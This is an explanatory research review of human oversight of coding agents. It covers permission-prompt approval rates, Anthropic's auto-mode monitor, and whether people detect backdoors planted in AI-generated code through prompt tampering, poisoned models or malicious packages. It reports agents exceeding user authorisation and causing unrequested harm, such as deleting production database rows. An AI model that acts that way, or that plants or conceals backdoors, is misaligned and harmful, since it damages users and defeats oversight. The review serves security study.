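Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor, and they were told it was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

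Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused 6 that it allowed. These figures determine the rest of the table:

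| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little even as a second check after auto mode. They refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone.

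#### Fatigue explains only part of it

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

The usual explanation, which Cursor gave when it introduced its own automated check in June, is that people stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. This is probably right, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them quickly, which would explain part of the drop.

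About 83% of the testers approved the command even early in a session, and fatigue can't explain that either. They may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a machine that wasn't theirs.

#### How well the result applies to real work

The last possibility is the most serious problem with the experiment, because a tester who approved a destructive command had no files of their own to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers working on their own machines may therefore catch more than 13.6%, though nobody has repeated the test there.

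The testers were probably also more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous. A command to run a script the agent has just written would be much harder to recognise as a threat.

The results also come from an announcement in which Anthropic was justifying a change to its product. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. It also doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the testers and auto mode each refused during the study. Those numbers matter to the comparison because a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had found in its March tests that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by its employees, so the 89% is unlikely to come from indiscriminate blocking.

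The 89% may not hold for less obvious cases. In the same March tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of deliberately ambiguous cases, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic reported.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the result believable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

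#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade how much harm each one contained. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

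Users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so these figures aren't a controlled comparison. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they would change if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other. The figures do show that manual approval failed to prevent some serious harm on real projects, but they don't show whether those users had read the approval prompts.

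### People catch more when they see more bad requests

Two smaller experiments found much higher catch rates. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in office tasks such as sending documents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The table includes only the participants who saw an ordinary prompt for each action.

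| Study | Participants | Requests they should have refused | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The volunteers without a software background probably caught more because a third to a half of the requests they saw were bad, which gave them reason to look. They are unlikely to be three or four times as vigilant as paid testers. The tasks also differed, and a plain description of an email is easier to judge than a shell command. In normal use of a coding agent, malicious commands are rare and most prompts are routine, so Anthropic's experiment is the most realistic of the three in that respect.

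Yan's participants were much better at stopping some unrequested actions than others. Of the 34, 27 refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, but only 4 refused to let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. The phone call looked helpful, as would a command to install a package with a sensible name.

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that people often lack the information to make a good decision, so inattention isn't the only problem. Participants who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second group, whose prompt also showed the exact details of the action, approved 43%. A third group saw the user's original restrictions and a full log of what the agent had done, and approved 32.5%.

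The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 39 seconds with the full log. At 39 seconds per prompt, someone who gets 100 prompts a day would spend more than an hour answering them.

### Careful code reviewers often approve actions without a close look

People who carefully review an agent's code do not always check its commands as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* describes a survey in August and September 2026 that asked 203 agent users about both habits. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents.

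The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The data are compatible with careful reviewers being anywhere from 19 percentage points less likely to 7 points more likely to approve something without a close look.

The 61% is less alarming than it seems, because it includes anyone who was lax about even one of the survey's seven types of action. The share who often approved a given type without close review ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected services. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be sensible, and the survey didn't cover which actions respondents had pre-approved in their settings.

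Respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what had changed, were less likely to approve without close review destructive commands and requests to read secrets. Respondents who gave their agents more independence were generally more likely to approve actions without close review, and did not compensate by checking the remaining prompts more closely.

#### Knowing about incidents does not go with more care

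Nearly three quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Only 46 people knew of none, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven action types less carefully than others did.

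Learning about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Those who know about incidents may be more willing to admit to approving commands carelessly, or they may watch the agent's output and rely on stopping it in time. Either way, the survey gives little reason to expect that warning developers about attacks will make them read permission prompts.

#### What people say they do with a prompt

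Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests, and let them choose more than one answer. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

These admissions are better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, since people have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own carelessness. The 47.7% figure is less reliable because people do have a reason to exaggerate how careful they are. If nearly half of the testers in Anthropic's experiment had read their prompts carefully, far more than 13.6% should have refused a clearly dangerous command, unless many of them didn't care what happened to the test environment.

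About 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These habits help when an agent suddenly asks to delete a folder, but they help less against prompt tampering, where the agent might ask only to run the script that the user requested.

People who want to decide case by case may also decide carelessly. Another group in Yan's experiment could set rules in advance to allow or forbid whole categories of action, but they set 81% of their rules to have the agent ask each time. When it asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Yan didn't assign all the rule-setters at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

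### Automated checks become the default

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, it wrote that switching was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approved every action by hand. In August, it argued that few people are that careful. From 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode.

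According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code. Organisations with special settings for health data still start in manual mode. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, according to the August announcement.

Cursor had already made a similar change. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the company's documentation, lists automated review as the default from June. Even users who have chosen to approve commands themselves can switch to automated review by accident. According to a reply in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on the company's forum, the approval box has a pre-ticked option to turn it on. Anyone who clicks "Run" without unticking that option changes the setting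 for later commands too.

For people who keep these defaults, a model now makes most of the decisions that used to depend on someone reading a prompt. But in the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March, edits to files inside the project folder went ahead without a check, on the grounds that the user could review them later. The check is also sometimes within an attacker's reach, because *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* found that requests for automated review pass through the same router as the agent's other traffic.

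## Why do people run code they have not read?

People run unread code mainly because they check it by running it. They are also less likely to read code that is long or hard to follow, or that comes with a confident explanation. Not reading can be sensible when tampering is rare and the machine holds little worth stealing.

### Running the code is the usual check

The clearest evidence comes from scientists who write programs for their research. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, published in September 2026, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty analysed 506 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided whether the output was acceptable. Respondents mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, reading it in 19.4%, using automated tests in 2.8%, and asking another person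 in 2.0%.

Respondents answered in free text, and nobody asked them directly whether they had read the code. The researchers counted only what people explicitly wrote, so someone who read every line but answered "I ran it" would not count as a reader. The 19.4% is therefore a minimum. The 52.8% is also a minimum, because the researchers did not count people as running the code if they mentioned only looking at its plot. The figures are good evidence of which check people think of first, but they don't show how many never read the code.

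Some tasks encourage people to stop at a trial run. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, running the code was the only check, probably because it looks like success when an error message disappears. One respondent reviewed code only after seeing that it worked, and concluded, "I guess I am frequently running untested code."

A trial run can set off a backdoor, and the correct result then reassures the user. But a correct result is almost no evidence that the request arrived intact. Let T mean that someone tampered with the request, and W that the program works. By Bayes' rule,

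odds(T | W) = odds(T) × P(W | T) / P(W | not T).

In Heibel and Lowd's experiments, planting a fixed starting value barely changed GPT-4o's pass rate, so a user who sees the program work should be just as suspicious of tampering as before. A memory leak, a clumsier addition, cut Claude 3 Opus's pass rate by about 16%, so a pass would lower the odds of tampering by only that proportion.

O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between how confident the scientists were in their evaluations and which checks they reported, or how many. Confidence in the evaluation correlated with confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). Trust may be partly replacing checking, although the brief written answers could also have hidden a real link between checking and confidence.

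### Vibe coding

Some people choose not to read the code. In a February 2025 post on X, reproduced in Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described "a new kind of coding I call 'vibe coding'", in which programmers "fully give in to the vibes" and "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy was using the editor Cursor, often by voice, and wrote, "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." He pasted error messages back to the AI without comment. If it couldn't fix a bug, he worked around the problem or asked for random changes until it went away.

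In his post, Karpathy described vibe coding as an amusing way to build things that didn't matter much, "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". People soon used the term more loosely, and Willison complained that it was losing its meaning. The post is evidence that a very capable programmer may choose not to read the code, but it does not describe how most professionals work. The experienced developers whom Huang and colleagues observed avoided pure vibe coding.

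In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Better agents give people less reason to read code to look for ordinary mistakes. But they don't make an intermediary less likely to alter the request, and if one does, a better model may write a backdoored program that works the first time.

### Trust in confident answers

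Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how it leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Prompt tampering could cause either. A user might install an attacker's package because the answer recommends it, or overlook a connection to an unknown server because the explanation does not mention it.

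About a third of the developers surveyed by Latif and colleagues admitted to habits such as inspecting an answer less when the AI presents it confidently. One had merged a change after only skimming it, because it came with a tidy summary of the difficult cases it supposedly handled. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also warns that fluent explanations and well-structured code can make an answer look more reliable than it is.

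Asking the model to explain its code may not help. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation of the photo script might help a programmer check it quickly. Someone who can't follow the code has to rely on the explanation, which the model wrote from the same altered prompt.

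It is reasonable to trust a model that has been right many times, but its record doesn't show that everyone who handles the request can be trusted. One of the routers that Liu and colleagues tested injected nothing for the first 50 requests, by which time a user could reasonably have stopped checking the code.

#### Security experiments before 2025 and since

The best-known experiments on trust and security are from before 2025. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Pearce and colleagues found exploitable weaknesses in roughly 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, wrote for high-risk scenarios. Those tools are long out of date, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about current models. Users' misplaced confidence may have lasted longer, because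 it depends on people as well as tools.

In a more recent study, *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers between November 2025 and January 2026. They then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks where security mattered but the instructions didn't mention it. Twelve either did not review the result for security or were satisfied with code that still had weaknesses.

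One developer told the researchers, "I become lazy with AI tools," and said he would overlook things and "not read line by line". But most participants did not fully trust the AI, typically rating their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Several described it as a junior colleague whose work needs checking, yet they did not consistently check its work in the sessions.

People who doubt the code may run it anyway, so over-trust can't be the whole explanation. Unlike Perry and colleagues' experiment, the study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show that the AI caused the lapses. Some participants may have cared less because the task was for research. One said he was satisfied with the output in the study but would not have been at work.

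### More code than people can read

Someone who reads ten lines a minute needs five minutes for a 50-line script and two and a half hours for a 1,500-line change. An agent can produce either in a few minutes. One scientist in O'Brien and colleagues' survey wrote that the longer and more complicated the code got, "the less I read it", and that they came to check it by running it instead.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the problem with two cost curves. Computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result falls more slowly, or rises, because it depends on scarce experts and on how long mistakes take to show up. Checking can then cost more than it is worth, even where it is technically possible. The model is theoretical, but developers describe a similar pattern. One quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026)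 said that development had become faster but the team now needed more time for review.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to build a theory of what makes code reviewers less careful. They labelled the claims in these documents with language models and worked out by hand how the claims fit together. In their theory, a heavier workload makes reviewers look less closely and makes them less willing to do the job well, and polished code makes this worse because it makes them less wary.

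The theory summarises what people in the industry believe, and the researchers present it as something to test. Some of the documents came from companies with products to sell, and AI may have written others. The documents are also mostly about reviewing a colleague's changes, which usually happens after the code has run.

Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in their GitHub data in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people, so more AI-written code did not necessarily mean less review on these projects. However, the developer who gave the agent its task may be the only person who looks at the result, and some trends reversed depending on whether the researchers counted that developer as a reviewer.

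### Code that somebody else wrote

Reading unfamiliar code is harder than rereading your own because you have to work out why each line is there, which you would usually remember if you had written it. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, this is especially hard with AI-written code because no person ever formed the intention behind it, so there is nobody to ask. A reader who finds an unexpected package in the photo script can't easily tell whether there is a good reason for it.

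Latif and colleagues tested developers on applications they had just built with AI. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. In the accompanying survey, 93.1% of respondents agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand.

Familiar conventions can help developers navigate code they didn't write. Two of the developers had typed almost none of their application, but their standing instructions had made the agent follow structures they already knew. They found their way around as quickly as the people who had written everything by hand. How unfamiliar the code is therefore depends partly on how a team sets up its tools, although an attacker can alter a file of standing instructions.

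### People who cannot read code

People who have never learned to program can't realistically read the code first. *Vibe Coding in Practice* calls people who can build software with AI but can't debug it "vulnerable developers". Huang and colleagues cite a study in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the AI as requests for help.

Non-developers seem to be aware of the risk. In a survey of vibe coders by Fawzy and colleagues, those who could program and those who couldn't gave similar answers about the quality of AI-generated code, including whether it can look correct and hide deeper problems. The groups also did not differ significantly in how far they trusted code they didn't fully understand. They did differ in what they could do about problems, and non-developers were more likely than professionals to respond to an error by asking the AI again instead of debugging.

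People who can read code don't always read it. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, scientists who mentioned reading the code had about as much programming experience as those who didn't. In Latif and colleagues' survey, however, developers with eight or more years' experience were far more likely to read every line. The scientists were describing a single task, and most did not program for a living, so they may never have learned to review code the way software teams expect.

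### Deadlines and money already spent

According to earlier research cited by Määttä and colleagues, developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task. Määttä and colleagues argue that deadlines, competition and rising expectations therefore reward people who evaluate generated code less carefully. So far, this argument is a reason for their survey of Finnish professionals and not a result of it, though the survey may test it.

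An interviewee in Bappy and colleagues' study blamed executives who push AI "too much without understanding the problems and vulnerabilities". Developers who run code unread under that kind of pressure may still know that it needs reading.

Experimental evidence on urgency is limited. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 37 people as they reviewed patches, or small changes to existing code. Labelling a patch as more or less urgent changed how they reviewed it and what they thought of its quality, but not whether they decided to reuse it. So time pressure may change how people review code without making them more willing to accept it. But the participants had been asked to review the code, and a deadline may do more harm by leading people to skip the review entirely.

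Money can also lead people to accept code they doubt. One developer in Latif and colleagues' sessions did so because he had already paid for the tokens, and planned to fix any bugs later. About 40% of the survey's respondents paid some or all of their AI costs themselves. Rejecting the code would not recover that money, and replacing it would cost more. Fixing code later can work for ordinary bugs, but it is too late if the program steals passwords the first time it runs.

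### Products that make running easier than reading

Many AI products let people run code with one click, and some put the button right beside the answer. This probably leads people to read less of the code, but nobody appears to have measured the button's effect. A fair test would give the same code to two similar groups of people, one with the button and one without.

The available evidence is indirect. The students who used Replit, which hides the code by default, seldom read it. Bappy and colleagues argue that coding assistants encourage people to think about what a program should do and leave security for later. All their participants used the same tool, so the study can't separate the effect of the tool's design from the effect of the participants' own habits.

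Changes to an interface can affect whether developers use insecure code. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues manipulated ChatGPT's answers and found that developers often trusted insecure suggestions. Security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of the insecure code. The effect of warnings may not last, though. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that people respond less to a warning they see repeatedly. The same seems to happen with permission prompts over a long session.

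Coding agents make the button less important because they run code as part of the job. A user who wants to read it first has to interrupt the agent or change its settings. Most scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey were not yet using such agents, so the survey doesn't show how people check code that runs before they see it.

### When it is reasonable not to read

Reading code takes time, and most generated code probably has no backdoor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when a missed defect seems unlikely to have serious consequences, "shallow review becomes the rational response" even for someone who means to be careful. It also cites studies in which people examined an AI's answers more closely when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. People who skip the reading may therefore be weighing the effort against the apparent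 risk, not just being lazy.

Much of the code is also disposable. *Vibe coding*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends the practice for throwaway software with a limited audience. Some scientists check a plot only by looking at it, and O'Brien and colleagues say this may be the right check for a cosmetic change. They decline to conclude that researchers check too little.

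#### A worked example

Let p be the chance that someone tampered with the request and the code contains a backdoor, s the chance that a reader would spot it, L the loss that spotting it would prevent, and C the cost of reading. As protection against tampering, reading pays when

p × s × L > C.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A 50-line script takes five minutes to read, or $5 of the reader's time at $60 an hour. A reader has a 30% chance of spotting a backdoor. The chance of tampering is 1 in 10,000 on an ordinary connection and 1 in 500 through an unknown reseller. The last two columns show p × s × L, the expected loss that reading prevents.

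| What the machine holds | Loss from a backdoor | Value of reading, ordinary connection | Value of reading, unknown reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing worth stealing | $500 | $0.015 | $0.30 |
| Personal passwords | $20,000 | $0.60 | $12 |
| Customer data | $2,000,000 | $60 | $1,200 |

On the empty machine, the effort of reading the code far outweighs the benefit, whichever connection is used. On the machine with personal passwords, reading is worthwhile only if the request went through the reseller. On the machine with customer data, it is worthwhile on both connections.

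Reading may no longer be worthwhile when the code is longer. At the same speed, reading a 1,500-line change would cost $150, more than the $60 it saves on the machine with customer data and an ordinary connection. For someone who can't read code, s is close to zero, so reading is not worthwhile however much is at stake.

People can also skim code instead of reading it in full. In the formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a light check catches the obvious errors, while deeper checks, such as redoing the calculation independently, take increasing effort. A skim may therefore be worthwhile when a full reading isn't, at least against a crude backdoor. Reading also has benefits that the formula doesn't include, such as finding ordinary bugs and learning how the program works.

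#### Where the argument for skipping is weakest

The damage unread code can do depends on what it can access on the machine, not on how important the script is. A throwaway program to rename photos can read the same files as any other program that runs under the user's account. Karpathy's weekend projects may have been disposable, but most people don't have a spare computer for running such projects.

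The person who decides whether to read the code may also not bear most of the loss. Suppose the $2,000,000 loss falls almost entirely on a company and its customers, and the employee who runs the script would lose only $1,000. Reading is worth $60 overall on an ordinary connection, but only 3 cents to the employee, who therefore has good personal reasons to skip it even though the company and its customers have good reasons to want the script read.

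The chance of tampering is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody has measured it, and attackers can choose victims who have more to lose or are less likely to check. Users can't learn it from experience either, because a program with a successful backdoor still works. Someone who has run a thousand scripts without noticing a problem may never have encountered a backdoor, or may have missed one.

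## Would a reader notice the backdoor?

Whether a reader would notice the backdoor depends mostly on what the attacker asked the model to add. Someone who reads every line of a short script has a fair chance of spotting a command that doesn't belong there, but a poor chance of recognising a security weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake. If the script uses an unfamiliar package with harmful code inside, the reader can see the package's name but not that code.

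| Addition | Example | What a reader needs to know to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An out-of-place command | A photo-renaming script that sends files to an unknown server | What the program is supposed to do |
| An unfamiliar package | The same script loads a package with a sensible name | Whether the program needs the package, and who publishes it |
| A weakness that looks like a mistake | A program that stores passwords uses an outdated encryption setting | Which settings are safe |

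An attacker can often get a similar result less visibly. Chua and colleagues hid their remote-access code in a package with an innocuous name, so the program itself only installed the package and called one function, whose name suggested logging.

### What the reader can compare the code with

A reviewer normally checks code against the request, but after prompt tampering the user has only the original request, not the altered one the model answered. The model's explanation is also based on the altered request, so it may describe the backdoor as part of the task.

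In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between pairs of AI-written security fixes. Participants favoured fixes that came with a clear explanation of how they removed the problem. Nobody had planted anything harmful in these fixes, but an attacker could easily use the altered request to ask for a convincing explanation.

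Passing tests can also mislead. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

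Participants with more Python experience resolved more defects, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven people. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the rise. If seeing a failure made participants more alert, the effect may fade quickly, since they caught 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

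The 39% doesn't apply directly to backdoors. These participants had a written list of requirements that the faulty code violated, whereas someone who asks for a photo script rarely specifies that it must not contact a server. However, an unwanted command is an extra line on the screen, which should be easier to notice than a missing check for an unusual input.

### Commands that don't belong

A reader doesn't need security training to notice an out-of-place command. A network connection in a 20-line script for renaming photos should look odd to anyone who can read the code. It would be much harder to notice in a program that already uploads photos, because that program already connects to other servers.

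An older experiment supports the idea that people find recognisable attacks more easily. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a code change of about 140 lines that failed to check a user's input properly. For some, the flaw allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which an outsider enters database commands as input. For others, the code accepted a negative number where this would benefit the user. The first group was much more likely to find the flaw.

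The researchers then warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, but 60 of the 146 still never found it. Both flaws were missing checks rather than added commands, so readers could miss a blatant addition much less often.

Reading every line of a short script before the first run is therefore probably good protection against an out-of-place command, though this is a judgement from how the code looks, not a measured rate. People often read less carefully than this requires. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command that was on their screen.

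### Packages with the harmful code elsewhere

Someone could read every line of a program and find nothing harmful if the harmful code is in a package that the program loads. It is more useful to ask whether the program needs the package. Two of the developers whom Huang and colleagues observed rejected packages on this basis, sometimes without reading the code.

This works less well when the program does need such a package and the attacker has supplied a lookalike. *ConfuGuard* (2025) describes a malicious copy of a legitimate Java package that looked identical at first glance but contained code to steal users' credentials over the network. A developer who opened it could still have missed the difference.

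A package's presence in a public registry is weak evidence that it is safe. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and neither reviews first-time uploads. *CHASE* (2026) reports that a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. Familiar packages are safer, but they can be compromised too. In December 2024, attackers put cryptocurrency-mining code into the official package of a well-known image-recognition tool.

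Reading the program thus protects the user only if it leads them to question the package before they install it. A malicious package can run its code during installation.

### Weaknesses that look like ordinary mistakes

The most detailed experiments with people concern planted weaknesses. Two of them used models with backdoors in their weights instead of altered requests, but this makes little difference to the reader, who receives working code with a flaw in it either way.

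#### Thirty developers with poisoned assistants

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh et al. (2023) recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used a poisoned tool that wrote whole snippets from a description, ten used a poisoned autocomplete tool, and ten had no AI tool. All of them had to write code to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database and find the internet address of a website. The researchers didn't tell them that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security.

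The table shows how many developers in each group ended up with each weakness in their code. The numbers in brackets are for those who got it by accepting the planted suggestion.

| Weakness | Snippet tool | Autocomplete tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Database query open to manipulation | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
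| System command open to manipulation | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Developers with the snippet tool accepted most of the planted weaknesses. They typically skimmed the code, checked that it produced the expected output and submitted it. Four said they weren't confident they understood the code.

Nine of the ten developers working without a tool wrote the database weakness themselves, so its presence in the other developers' code can't simply be attributed to the poisoned tool. The tool had a much larger effect on the system command, where most unassisted developers had left a setting at its safe default without thinking about it, while the tool's suggestion switched it to the unsafe value.

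Security expertise didn't reliably help. Twelve of the 30 developers worked in security, and none of the eight who had a poisoned tool used a secure encryption key. Most of the experts knew the general risks but said they had focused on making the program work in the limited time. One had already chosen a safe encryption mode but accepted a weak one when the tool suggested it during a fix for an unrelated error. Another developer rejected the tool's code on two tasks, but only because he doubted it would work.

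The programs were not the developers' own work, and some developers might have been more careful with code they had to maintain. Nobody asked them to look for flaws, so the study measures what people let through while trying to get a program working. Someone who has just asked an AI model for code is usually in the same situation.

#### The CODEBREAKER study

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CODEBREAKER, an attack that trains a model to suggest code with disguised weaknesses. They tested it on ten people with an average of 5.7 years' programming experience, six of whom had a security background. Each participant used the poisoned model to build part of a web application, then a clean model to build a simple chat server. They could review each suggestion before accepting or rejecting it.

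The web application code contained two planted weaknesses, and all ten participants finished with at least one of them in their programs. Nine copied the code without careful review. The tenth edited it slightly because he was dissatisfied with how code from such tools worked, but the planted weakness remained.

Eight of Yan and colleagues' ten participants accepted the poisoned model's code and seven accepted the clean model's, which is not a statistically significant difference. The eight are apparently those who accepted both weaknesses unchanged. This result is weak evidence that people can't tell the two models' code apart, because a test with ten people could easily miss a large difference in acceptance. Everyone also used the poisoned model first and on a different task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of task and order.

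#### Noticing a flaw without suspecting an attack

Developers may miss a backdoor even when told that security matters. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) told 44 professional developers that the researchers would evaluate security, then had them complete security-related tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure program either way, and many didn't realise that theirs was insecure. These weaknesses were accidental, but developers who can't see one are unlikely to see the same weakness when an attacker has planted it.

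Those who do see it will probably take it for a mistake, because AI models make so many. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, found vulnerabilities in code from all seven models they tested, most of them of high or critical severity. With T again standing for tampering, finding a flaw changes the odds as follows:

odds(T | flaw) = odds(T) × P(flaw | T) / P(flaw | not T).

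If the chance of tampering is 1 in 10,000 and one honest program in ten contains the same flaw, finding the flaw raises the chance of tampering to about 1 in 1,000 at most, because a tampered program can be no more than ten times as likely as an honest one to contain it. An honest program for renaming photos would almost never contact an unknown server, so finding one that does could multiply the odds of tampering by thousands.

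A reader who takes the flaw for an ordinary mistake and fixes it removes the danger from that program. But they have no reason to stop using the intermediary, which can plant a different flaw in the next program. Ordinary reading gives little protection against this kind of backdoor, and most of that protection comes from readers who know the specific weakness and check for it.

### AKRASIA's test with two readers

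Chua and colleagues report that AKRASIA evades human inspection as well as automated defences. To test human inspection, they had two experienced developers, neither an author, each review 35 samples, five from each of seven categories. The categories included several versions of the attack and some harmless answers. Each category's result rests on ten judgements.

The readers noticed the attack's effect in all ten judgements of the simplest version. When the altered prompt also told the model to hide the marker that triggers the attack, they noticed the effect in only three of ten. Across the concealed versions, they noticed it 30% to 70% of the time.

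The samples were almost certainly wrong answers to coding questions, not programs with harmful additions. The readers had to detect "misclassification", the paper's term for steering a model to a wrong answer. The test also included versions in which the model invents a justification for its answer. The researchers used those versions for questions with a set answer, but not in their main test of generated programs.

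A wrong answer gives a reader something to check, but a working program with a backdoor doesn't. In one published example, the model's explanation was that option A was correct and option B wouldn't run, but its answer was B. Anyone following the explanation could have caught the contradiction.

The sample is also too small to give a useful rate. Three out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, and even that range assumes ten independent judgements, although both readers judged the same samples. The test shows that experienced developers can miss a manipulated answer, but not how often someone would notice an unwanted package in a program.

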